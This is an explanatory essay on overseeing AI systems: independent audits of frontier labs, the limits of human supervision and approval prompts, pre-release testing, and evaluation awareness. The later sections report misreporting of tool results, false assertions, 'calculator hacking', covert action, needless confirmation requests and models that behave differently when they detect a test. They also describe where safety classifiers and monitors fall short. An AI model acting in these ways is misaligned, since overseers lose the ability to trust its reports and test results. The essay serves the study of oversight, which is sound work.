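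Amodei asked for much more at the end of November. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law with five elements, including compulsory audits and embedded evaluators. According to InfoCom's Greek report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), government agencies or licensed outsiders would do the testing, and a company that passed would remain liable for any harm its models caused. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) notes that the government could block models it judged unsafe. The voluntary arrangements lack this power, and at present METR's only sanction is a critical report.

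### Can auditors stay independent?

Auditors who share an office with the people they assess may come to like them. Chiodo, who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, imagines them going to staff drinks on Friday nights until "the staffers become almost your friends". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law who directs a consultancy, told Krywko that embedding auditors was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet Chiodo also insists that auditors need access to people, which makes the risk hard to avoid. The usual compromise is to rotate the auditors. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes replacing a company's assessors after a set period, as British rules already require for the auditors of listed companies. Each new team must learn how the company works, so rotating too often would also weaken the audit.

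The right to publish is a better safeguard than distance between the auditor and the company, because a friendly auditor who must put her evidence in writing has less room to be lenient. Chiodo doubts that this right helps much if the company can redact the report. He says a developer that reserves the power to withhold things has "already lost the game in terms of safety". This goes too far, since an unredacted report could contain instructions for an attack. METR can dispute a redaction in public, which deals with much of the problem, but it cannot reveal the redacted text, so readers will have to decide whether to believe METR or the company.

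Financial conflicts of interest are harder to deal with. Koivula and Tlaie recall Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and that ignored signs of fraud. Anthropic raised a similar worry in September when it chose Accenture, a consulting firm that also promotes Anthropic's products to businesses, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter saying that an independent evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer and should not accept payment that depends on its findings. Accenture would have trouble meeting the first condition because of its promotional work for Anthropic.

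Anthropic agrees that the money should eventually come from governments or a common pool. Under Koivula and Tlaie's design for a pool, each large developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, and the fund would choose and pay the assessors. No developer could then punish a harsh auditor by hiring another. Koivula and Tlaie estimate each contribution at $10 million to $50 million, which looks small beside what one client can offer. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year. A pool would need a larger levy to compete for the same experts.

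An evaluator can also depend on a developer without taking its money. METR accepts no payment from AI companies, but it acknowledges that it has a reason to stay on cordial terms with them because it needs unreleased models and free computing time. It also shares a building with some of their staff. Its report on GPT-5.6 Sol carried a note that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the report. Evaluators accept such terms because the companies "have all the bargaining power", as Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR. A legal right of access would reduce this dependence more than any code of ethics could.

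A shortage of qualified people makes independent audit more difficult. Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit Fathom campaigns for independent verification, estimates that the world has a few dozen evaluation organisations. People who know enough to audit a leading developer have often worked for one, or have friends who do. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs on METR's team: "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the paperwork. Security companies stand to gain if developers need more outside testers, but the banks that Anthropic cites as a model do have much larger resident teams.

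Six people can, however, check a few claims properly. Apollo has divided its task at OpenAI into four claims, one of which is that no model has tried to subvert the company's controls during internal use. A small team can look for counterexamples to such a claim and then report which parts of the company it did not examine. AI agents may help with the reading, though investigators of the Hugging Face break-in found that their agents' analyses were often wrong or overconfident.

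Anthropic and OpenAI both admit that there are no agreed standards, and evaluators have begun to write some. Several organisations follow AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions under which they disclose how an evaluation was run and any conflicts of interest. It says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about biology, agreed with OpenAI on five days for Astra but got four, so it cut down its assessment and disclosed that it had. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* proposes that evaluators also report which system they tested, with what tools and resources, and how they checked their results. Disclosure did not guarantee SecureBio more time, but it let readers see that four days was too few.

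### New York City's audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, employers in New York City have had to obtain an independent audit before using certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. Local Law 144 requires the audit to be less than a year old and the employer to publish a summary. The auditor must not have helped build or use the tool, and must not have a financial interest in the employer or the seller.

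For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, the auditor divides the share of applicants the tool selects by the share it selects from the group with the highest selection rate. If the tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the *impact ratio* for women is 21/30, or 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. But the city's law sets no minimum ratio, and an employer may keep using a tool that scores badly.

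*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 students checked 391 employers for the documents required by New York City's Local Law 144 and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no published audit may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool doesn't count, or may be ignoring the law, and an outsider cannot tell which. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had good reason to decide that the law did not apply to them.

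Enforcement was weak as well. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city department responsible. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. Few complaints are to be expected, since rejected applicants seldom know that software ranked them, let alone that it should have been audited.

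Some of these problems should be smaller for the most advanced AI models. Only a handful of companies build them, everyone knows who they are, and a law can define its scope by something measurable, such as the computing power used in training. None could plausibly claim that an audit law for frontier models did not apply to it. One missing report out of six would also be easier to notice than several hundred missing reports.

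Auditors of frontier models have no equivalent of the formula New York's auditors used, which anyone can check, so a developer has even more room to choose a favourable question. The suspicious run of good results is a reason for caution about reports that need the developer's approval, as SecureBio's does at Anthropic. If only approved reports appear, a reader cannot tell a safe company from one that suppresses bad news. Illinois will also need officials who can recognise a poor audit, since New York's department missed at least 16 possible violations in documents far simpler than a safety case.

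## Can people notice when an opaque system is wrong?

Between audits, the person supervising an AI system is best placed to catch its mistakes. She has to decide in each case whether to accept its answer or overrule it.

Suppose a doctor and an AI system each judge whether a scan shows a tumour. The AI is right 90% of the time and the doctor 80%. Their errors are independent, so a scan that misleads one is no more likely than any other to mislead the other. In 100 typical scans:

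| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 72 | 18 |
| AI wrong | 8 | 2 |

The doctor and the AI disagree on 26 of the 100 scans, and the AI is right on 18 of those, or 69%. A doctor who always overrides the AI corrects 8 errors and introduces 18, so accuracy falls from 90% to her own 80%. If she settles each disagreement by tossing a coin, accuracy falls to 85%. If she always knew which of them was right, accuracy would rise to 98%.

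Let *h* be the share of the AI's 8 disputed errors that she overrides, and *f* the share of its 18 disputed correct answers that she overrides. The accuracy of the pair, in per cent, is

90 + 8*h* − 18*f*.

Her oversight raises accuracy only if *h* is more than 2.25 times *f*. For example, if she overrides three-quarters of the disputed errors and a quarter of the disputed correct answers, the pair reaches 91.5% accuracy. To improve on the AI, she needs to know when her own judgement is better, which is a different skill from reading scans.

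The calculation counts every error equally. If a missed tumour is much worse than an unnecessary follow-up scan, a doctor who catches a few tumours the AI missed may be worth having even if she lowers overall accuracy. In practice, she and the AI will also make some of the same errors, because some scans are hard for everyone, so she will catch fewer of the AI's errors.

### What people do with an AI's advice

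In 2019 Ben Green and Yiling Chen studied how people use pretrial risk scores such as COMPAS. They asked several hundred online workers to read short profiles of defendants and estimate how likely each was to miss a court date or be arrested if released. Some of the workers also saw a statistical model's estimate. Seeing this estimate improved their predictions, but copying it would have improved them more. They could not reliably judge the model's accuracy or their own. They also used the score unevenly, which raised their estimates for Black defendants and lowered them for white ones. The workers were not judges, who may behave differently, but the experiment shows that a human check can add bias.

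Expertise helps people notice when an opaque system is wrong, but even experts often miss its errors. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, 12 of which were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 45%, so automation bias affected even people who knew how to read the images well.

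*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports results as *g*, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as a supervisor does.

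The average conceals a large difference. When people were better than the AI at the task, the pair outperformed both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the pair fell short of it (*g* = −0.54). One experiment that used the same design for several tasks illustrates both results:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

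If people's errors were independent of the AI's, and people kept every answer on which they agreed with it, these figures imply that they settled disagreements about the hotel reviews correctly about 60% of the time and disagreements about the birds correctly about 86% of the time. Deferring to the AI in the hotel disagreements would have been right 69% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, human oversight works best on tasks that people still do better than the AI, which are also the tasks where an organisation has least reason to use one.

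Results also varied by task: human-AI pairs did worse than the better partner alone when choosing between fixed options, and somewhat better when creating content such as text or images, although that gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference, which weakens the case that explanations make supervisors effective.

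Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise with 420 papers on generative AI, which writes text or makes images. Again, people did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.53), but the pair did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may be wrong. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a measurement of the AI alone. Still, the main result now appears in two largely separate bodies of research.

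Pairs of a person and an AI gained more over people working alone when the AI was the stronger partner. A hospital that gives its doctors a better AI can therefore expect better diagnoses than before, though perhaps not as good as the AI's own. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, infer from the 2024 results that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. That conclusion is too strong, because those results compare the pair with the AI alone.

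Green argued in 2022 that people cannot do what oversight rules require, and that such rules therefore "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government" (quoted by Wilson and colleagues). An agency criticised for using an algorithm can answer that an official reviews every decision, even if the official almost never catches a mistake. The review can also weaken people's legal position. Some protections in European data law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so an organisation has a reason to add a reviewer who changes nothing. Britain's data regulator, however, insists that the reviewer's contribution must be meaningful.

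Green proposed requiring agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt the algorithm. The experiments support him because they show that nobody can assume oversight works just because a qualified person is present. Supervision does not always fail, though, since people did very well with the birds.

### Why a more reliable system is harder to supervise

Suppose the hospital replaces its AI with one that is right 99% of the time, and keeps the same doctor. In 1,000 scans they now disagree on 206, and the AI is right on 198 of them. To raise accuracy in these disagreements, she must be about 25 times as likely to override the AI when it is wrong as when it is right. With the old AI, she raised accuracy by overriding three-quarters of the disputed errors and a quarter of the disputed correct answers. If she overrides the new AI at the same rates, she lowers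 accuracy from 99% to just under 95%.

She would do better to override less often, but rare errors are easier to miss. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, somewhat as airport staff look for weapons in X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. After dozens of pictures without a tool, people expect the next one to have none and stop searching sooner.

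Supervisors may also lose the skill that qualified them. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on Polish doctors who had begun to use an AI system that points out growths during colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the system arrived and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so a change in the patients or the workload may explain some of the drop. If using AI does weaken doctors' skills, they gradually become less able to take over from it, and a hospital that measured those skills when it installed the AI would overestimate how well its doctors could check it a year later.

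Many supervisors have too little time as well. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked experts in psychology and computer science to check an AI system's marking of students' tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of answers the AI marked badly, or to concentrate on borderline cases. The workshops recorded how people felt about the work rather than how many errors they found, but a person with 15 seconds per answer can do little more than see whether the mark looks odd.

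### When the result looks right

The doctor can compare the system's single answer with her own. An agent is harder to check because its result can look right even when the steps behind it are wrong.

In the computational biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, researchers asked an agent to analyse videos of fruit flies and compare how fast the flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed, then averaged across the group. Instead it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at about the average speed, so the final numbers fell within the permitted margin and the agent would have passed an automatic check. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps. With a less typical fly, the same method would have given a wrong answer in a file that looked just as tidy.

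Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one. If an agent moves data between two such languages without adjusting for this, every label shifts by one video frame, but the program runs without an error message and the graph still looks plausible.

The lead researcher could check for some mistakes in a few seconds. A walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so he plotted the movements of the two legs and looked for lines that rose and fell in turn. If they did not, something had gone wrong earlier. The check requires knowledge of flies rather than AI. It would not reveal a shift of one frame, because the lines would still alternate.

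Reading everything an agent did is rarely practical. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents answered a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and their log was 7,230 words long. Checking the answer with an atlas would have been quicker than reading the log, but it would not have shown whether the agents' method was sound.

### How often people stop an agent

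Programmers have the most experience supervising agents, and the companies that make coding agents can count what programmers do. For a long time, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

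A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. If 97% of the requests were harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 97%. To find out whether people notice the dangerous ones, somebody has to know which requests are dangerous.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

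The decline shows how quickly attention fades, but it is more worrying that more than four in five testers missed the command even when they were fresh. Fatigue therefore explains only part of the failure. Real users may be more careful than the testers, who had no projects of their own to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing these requests with an automatic check. Real users would still have to do several times better before their approval offered much protection.

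Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers about their own habits. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, such as running commands or connecting to outside services. The figure was 67% among the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who carefully review an agent's code may therefore still give its actions little scrutiny, even though a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

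Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, but the difference remained when Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. The developers described their own behaviour and were not a representative sample, so the overall pattern matters more than the exact percentages.

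Some users stop reviewing agents' actions altogether. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in users' review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 the request gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

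Users can also interrupt an agent while it works. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an earlier study by Anthropic, found that new users interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rose with experience.

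This could be a sensible change from checking every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. But an interruption shows only that the user noticed something, often something other than a danger. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Users seem to be better at noticing that an agent isn't doing what they want than that it is about to do damage.

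### Judging before seeing the answer

If a doctor reads a scan before she sees the AI's answer, the answer cannot influence her first impression. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and similar methods on 199 people, who used an AI system's advice to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide first, and others had to wait for the advice or ask for it. These methods made people less likely to follow bad advice than showing them the advice with an explanation did, though they still followed some of it. People also gave the lowest ratings to the methods that helped most, so a company that designs around users' preferences would probably drop them.

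The larger drawback is labour, because the doctor has to read every scan as if there were no AI. She will now notice all 26 disagreements per 100 scans, but she still has to settle them. One solution is to send those scans to a second doctor without saying which answer came from the AI. If he is also right 80% of the time, and his errors are independent of hers and the AI's, he will settle 80% of the disagreements correctly. Accuracy then rises to 92.8%. For 1,000 scans, the hospital pays for 1,260 readings and gets 28 more right answers than from the AI alone. That may be worth the money for tumours but not for hotel reviews. The gain will be smaller if both doctors find the same scans difficult.

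### Planting known errors

Airports have long used software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real luggage to test whether staff notice them. An organisation could test the supervisors of an AI system in the same way. A supervisor who sees 1,000 outputs with one real error may miss it without anyone knowing, but if the organisation plants 20 more errors, it can count how many of those she catches. The planted errors also raise the share of bad outputs from 0.1% to about 2%, which should make her expect errors more.

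Anthropic's experiment shows that planting errors can measure people's vigilance over an agent without putting anyone's files at risk. It did not test whether planting errors routinely, and telling people which ones they missed, would make them more careful. Each planted error takes some of the supervisor's time, and the organisation has to make sure that none takes effect. A small number of planted errors also gives only a rough estimate. A supervisor who catches 10 out of 20 might have a true detection rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%. She may also become good at spotting planted errors, which are designed to be found, but remain poor at spotting real ones.

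### Asking less often, about things people can judge

The other remedy is to ask users for fewer approvals and reserve them for decisions that matter. In Anthropic's auto mode, a *classifier* (an AI model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous) decides on most of the actions that would otherwise need approval. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's account of what it is doing, so that account cannot mislead it. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval.

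The classifier blocked 89% of the planted commands in the experiment. It missed 116, and the human testers caught only six of those, so also requiring a person's approval would have added almost nothing. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users choose their own mode and may do different kinds of work in each.

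In an earlier test, Anthropic found that the classifier let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had actually attempted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For instance, someone might ask an agent to tidy up a piece of work without meaning it to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves, and says that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who approves every action carefully. The experiment suggests that few people are that careful. But users of auto mode depend on one opaque system to check another, and have to rely on the developer's tests for evidence that the check works.

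The remaining approval requests should be about things a person can understand. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, compared with 3% of single actions. Many of those rejections may have been matters of taste, but the users were evidently reading the plans. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that plans and previews of changes give the reviewer the most information, while most requests in actual products show only a line of code. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code were also less likely to approve several kinds of risky action, though they may have been more careful people. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) proposes that requests show whether the action can be undone, which would take the user almost no effort to read.

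An organisation can also divide the work in advance, giving the AI the parts it does better and people the rest. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that had tried this, too few to settle whether it helped. By 2026 there were more, and they found that human-AI pairs that divided the work did better than those that did not, though other differences between the experiments could explain this. Dividing the work requires someone to find out beforehand what the AI is good at, and to check again whenever the developer changes it. Nobody reviews the AI's share as it is done, so its errors there will reach users unless a test has caught them first.

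## Do tests before release predict failures in use?

A test before release samples an AI system's behaviour, and the sample can mislead in three ways. It may have too few cases to include a rare failure, its cases may differ from what users will ask, or the model may behave differently because it detects the test.

### Too few cases

If a failure occurs in a share *p* of responses, the chance that *n* independent responses are all free of it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the failure occurs once in 100,000 responses, a developer who runs 10,000 trials has a 90.5% chance of never seeing it. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, she needs about 300,000 trials, as the auditor of the medical chatbot did.

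More often she already has a clean result and wants to know how bad the system could still be. She can look for the failure rate at which a clean result would be a one-in-20 fluke:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If *n* trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. No failures in a test of 1,000 questions therefore puts the rate below about 0.3%. ChatGPT gets some 40 million health questions a day, so a 0.3% failure rate would mean 120,000 dangerous replies daily.

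The rule assumes that each trial is an independent, random draw from the questions users will ask. If the developer sends 300,000 rewordings of one question, she learns little about how the system answers the others. The rule also assumes that whoever marks the answers notices every failure. If the marker notices only half, the limit doubles to 6/*n*.

Measuring a failure rate takes more trials than ruling one out. In a million responses, a failure with a rate of 1 in 100,000 occurs 10 times on average, but chance can make the count anything from about 4 to 17. Two equally safe models could easily fail 7 and 13 times.

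*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes a partial way round these numbers, which is to alter a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful replies much more often. Suppose the unsafe version gives a certain dangerous reply once in 10 attempts. A language model assigns a probability to every fragment of text it writes, so the tester can calculate how likely the original model was to write the same reply. If the original was 100,000 times less likely to write it, its own rate is about one in a million, and a few hundred attempts with the unsafe version are enough to estimate this. The technique, known as importance sampling, works on one question at a time. It can show how often a model would recommend bromide to someone who asks for a substitute for chloride, but only if a tester thinks to try that question.

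### Cases unlike those in use

Nobody can write 300,000 good test questions by hand, so testers write fewer and make them difficult. This finds failures quickly, but it is a poor way to learn how common they are.

Suppose that one health question in 10,000 is a trap, such as a request for a chloride substitute. The old model fails on 10% of the traps and never on ordinary questions, so its misbehaviour rate is 1 per 100,000 responses. The new model fails on 5% of the traps, but also on one ordinary question in 50,000, so its rate is 2.5 per 100,000. A test made up only of traps would find that the new model fails half as often as the old one, even though it fails two and a half times as often in use.

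A new model can fail more often than its predecessor in tests before release but less often in use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI, the researchers' employer. OpenAI tests its models on what it calls Challenging Prompts, which are real messages that made earlier models misbehave. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, the failure rate on the prompts about violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but such failures among actual users fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 responses.

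A test's length matters as well as its difficulty. In a November 2026 paper, Anthropic argued that single-question tests and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves in real situations. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* explains that a model may answer properly at first but give harmful information after the user rephrases the request several times.

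### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues' alternative is to let earlier users supply the questions. They call the method Deployment Simulation, and it has five steps:

1. The developer draws a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cuts each one off just after a message from the user.
2. The new model, which nobody outside the company has used yet, writes the next reply.
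3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the developer has not seen before.
4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the instructions for recognising each one, and counts how often each occurs. The counts are its forecast of what users will encounter.
5. After the release, the developer applies the same instructions to real conversations with the new model, and publishes how close the forecast came.

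The fifth step is unusual. A score on an ordinary safety test is hard to prove wrong because it isn't a prediction of any particular outcome, but a forecast of 12 failures per 100,000 responses can be compared with the actual rate, which would show whether it was badly wrong and by how much.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four successive models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Some were content that OpenAI forbids, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and others were forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to be working in the background. The study used another model, GPT-5 Thinking, to classify each reply by these categories.

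Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The model had been in use for weeks by then, but they did not look at the outcomes until the next day. Their forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

### How good the forecasts were

A developer deciding whether to release a model first wants to know whether a given problem will become more or less common. Across three releases, Williams and colleagues examined the 13 cases in which the rate of a forbidden-content category changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

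This is a good result on a small sample. Three of the six misses for the difficult prompts were in the extremism category, where the test found no failures in any model and so predicted no change. Without those three changes, the simulation was right on 9 out of 10 and the difficult prompts on 7. Only four of the 13 changes were for GPT-5.4, the one model with frozen forecasts. The simulation predicted all four correctly, and the difficult prompts predicted two.

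Forecasting the actual rates was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the study, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so that a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically have produced a forecast of 15 or about 7. A selection of the figures for GPT-5.4 shows how much the quality varied:

| Behaviour (per 100,000 responses) | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
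|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Misreporting of tools, in the first row, more than tripled, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. The forecast in the last row, for calculator hacking, was 21 times too low. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had searched for something. This is fairly harmless, but it tripled when a developer who relied on the forecast would have expected it to nearly disappear.

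By the measure that Williams and colleagues had chosen in advance, the simulation was also no more accurate on average than assuming that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one (*p* = 0.66). It was more accurate than this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, with 8 of these among the 11 categories where rates changed a lot and 3 among the 9 where they changed little. The result for large changes is less impressive than it looks, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly where a large change occurred, and nobody knows before release which categories those will be.

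The simulation estimated GPT-5.4's rates more accurately than the difficult prompts did in 6 of 9 categories (*p* = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not treat this as confirmation, because they corrected a mistake in the calculations for the difficult prompts after seeing the outcomes. In the forecasts they had registered before the release, the simulation was more accurate in 7 of 9 categories, but chance could explain that result (*p* = 0.13).

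To find out why some forecasts went wrong, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer again in its own users' conversations. The questions now matched real use exactly, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulation. Most of the largest errors remained. The researchers estimate that with a perfect copy of ChatGPT's working environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. They suspect they ran the model through different software from the kind that serves users, and they have since fixed this. If they are right, the next set of forecasts should be much better, and a new frozen forecast would test this.

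Some of the error may be unavoidable, because there is no single true rate to predict. The typical misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week within one model's life than it did between successive models. OpenAI changes its models' standing instructions after release, and users change what they ask.

The third step of the method, the search for new kinds of misbehaviour, has had only one real trial. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues showed afterwards that their audit would have found it before the release. It was the only new form of misbehaviour they knew of in ChatGPT over the whole period, and because it was common, the trial was not very demanding. After GPT-5.4's release they searched 700,000 conversations and found nothing new. They infer that no new kind occurred more often than about 3 times in 100,000, assuming the audit never overlooks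 something that appears at least 10 times.

### When the model recognises the test

The rule of three and the simulation both depend on a model behaving the same way in a test as in use. It may not do so if it can tell that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Fortune (2025) reported that when testers checked whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would go along with a user's political views, its reply included "I think you're testing me" and a request that they be honest about it.

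Ordinary tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified between 98.9% and 100% of the records from six kinds of ordinary test as tests, often because the questions looked like an exam. It also classified 5.38% of real conversations as tests. Many of these seem to have come from users who were trying the model out or asking for homework help. The figure for conversations simulated by replay was 5.12%, so by this measure they look almost the same as real use.

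A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while taking it. GPT-5.2 identified nearly all the problems from a mathematics competition as tests, but it never mentioned being in an alignment test in its reasoning while solving them. In tests of whether a model would scheme against its developer, the reasoning mentioned being in an alignment test in 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use and 0.007% in the simulation.

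A test's validity depends on whether the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested, and in which direction. The usual fear is that it behaves better. *SayDo* (2026), which had models control a simulated robot, found some support for this. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash suspected a test, 24% of its attempts at hazardous tasks were unsafe, compared with 39% when it did not. A developer who measured only the attempts where the model suspected a test would underestimate the danger. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) points to a related problem with training. When OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to act covertly, the models acted covertly less often but also became more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may exist only in tests.

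Models can also do worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations in real use. The test measured whether a coding agent respects warnings it comes across during a task. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57% to 84% of the test cases and in 5% to 24% of the real ones.

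This seems to have happened because the models guessed wrongly what the test was for. Those that guessed correctly respected the warning 61.3% of the time, compared with only 22.8% for those that took it for a test of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The lower figure makes sense, since a good agent should ignore planted instructions. When Hsu and Arnesen then told the models only that this was a test, the results did not change significantly. Naming the right purpose improved the results substantially, and naming the wrong one made them substantially worse.

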